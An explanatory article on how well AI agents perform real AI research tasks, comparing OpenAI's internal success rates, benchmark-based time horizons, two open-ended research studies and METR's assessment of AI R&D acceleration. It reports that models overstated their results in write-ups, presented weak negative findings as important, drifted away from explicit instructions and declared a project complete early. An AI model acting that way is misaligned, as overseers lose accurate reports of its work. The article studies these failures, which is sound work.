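OpenAI's figures come from tasks that its research staff gave to coding agents during their normal work. According to the company's September 2026 report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the results exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

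From March to October, the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, as OpenAI reported in November. It varied even more between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with two from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on technical questions and on environments:

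| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Task length may explain some of these differences, because the breakdown doesn't control for it. But doubling the length lowered the success rate only from 46% to 35%, so the kind of work probably matters a lot too.

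An agent that needs help can still be useful. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

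Google DeepMind has published similar data for one period. According to the headings in Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and some parts are becoming automated while people remain involved.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to work out how long a task can be if an agent is to succeed 80% of the time. He puts the limit at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

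Naam's 16 minutes is generous, because he raised it to allow for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two October success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a slope of 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

The benchmark side of the comparison is less certain. The 80% horizon of almost nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, is an estimate, not a METR measurement. It comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80% horizon. METR's four-hour 80% horizon for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview is only 15 times OpenAI's figure.

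The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR's testers were skilled but new to the projects, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a 16-minute task could take one of METR's testers as long as 2 hours 40 minutes. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. But tenfold is the largest estimate, so the real correction is probably smaller.

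Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that changes in what they choose may explain part of the improvement since March. The figures overstate the models' progress if staff have learned to pick tasks that agents do well, but understate it if staff have begun to trust agents with harder work.

Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that agents are less reliable on real work than benchmarks suggest, but it's a poor measure of how much less, and it doesn't explain why. Timothy B. Lee points out that tasks at work are often connected to other tasks, that the goal can change, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. A researcher's request may also leave out something a colleague would know. An agent that remembers every word of the request will still do the wrong thing if it can't find the missing detail.

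### Research questions without an answer key

Most tasks in OpenAI's data were parts of a project that a person was directing. Two studies tested whether agents could take on a whole research question.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, for which it asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented the method, because they already knew of it.

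Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a more open-ended test, which was to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents couldn't look up the findings because the papers weren't public, and the papers' authors later graded the answers. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, 3,000 dollars to spend on model use, computing power for experiments, and full web access.

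The agents did all the engineering without help. They set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers. They also proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken. But they soon rejected their own ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as important findings. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

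Some of these failures resemble those in earlier sections. The agents had explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be, but they gradually stopped following all three. Both papers would have been ineligible for submission. An automatic page count could have caught at least the excess length.

The agents failed mainly in judgement. They asked for AI reviews of their drafts. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and in dozens of rounds they never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text but kept the same experiments. They had given up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again.

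More time or money probably wouldn't have helped much. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that one agent declared its project complete seven hours early, and that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools.

The graders, who also helped write the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample, although a second test on one of them, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, reproduced nearly all the same failures. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team argue that the graders' knowledge is also a strength, because they had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review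 would have been blind but inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### Faster progress with people in charge

AI companies are progressing quickly despite these failures. METR examined the pace in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

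Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by doing research alone. An unreliable agent can save a lot of time in this role. Suppose that a task would take a researcher a time $T$, that an agent succeeds with probability $p$, and that giving it the task and checking the result takes a time $c$. If the researcher has to redo every failed task from scratch, then

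$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{T}{c + (1-p)T}$$

For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate and 20 minutes of checking, the speed-up is about 1.5. If checking takes 83 minutes, the benefit disappears. These figures also assume that the researcher notices every failure, which is much easier when a program crashes than when an experiment is badly designed.

People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

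Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. The scores come from benchmarks, so they show faster progress on well-specified tasks, but not necessarily on the kind of research Kirgis and colleagues tested.

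### A lasting limit or a delay?

One view is that progress on benchmarks won't fix models' weakness at messy work. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a program can score each attempt, but no program can reliably score a new research idea. Naam adds that the gap between benchmark results and performance on messy work is growing. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts predicted.

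The same rough fit as before shows a similar pattern over a longer period:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. We would expect this if some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, because being able to work for longer wouldn't help with those. However, drawing conclusions about 15-minute tasks from success rates on tasks of two to eight hours is risky.

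The other view is that real work follows the benchmarks after a delay. OpenAI's 50% horizon in October was about the same as the one METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025, 14 months earlier. In March, the delay was about a year. These figures support the idea of a delay, but they don't show it getting shorter.

The freelance projects do suggest that the gap is closing. METR's curve, with a slope of 0.8, predicts how often a model should succeed on a task of 11.5 hours, the length of the median project:

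| Model | 50% horizon used | Predicted success | Score on the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (October 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 22% | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 27 hours | 66% | 41.3% |

The predictions are crude, because the projects vary widely in length and many require design skills that METR doesn't test. Companies may also have trained their models on similar projects since the index appeared. Still, GPT-5's success rate was less than a tenth of what was predicted, while Fable 5.2's was more than three-fifths.

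A shrinking delay is therefore the better explanation for work with a complete brief and a result that a client can judge. The evidence on open-ended research is much more limited, and both studies began with models that are no longer the best. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones, including Claude Fable 5, on a larger set of papers. They will need new questions because one of the two original papers is now public and an agent could find its answer on the web.
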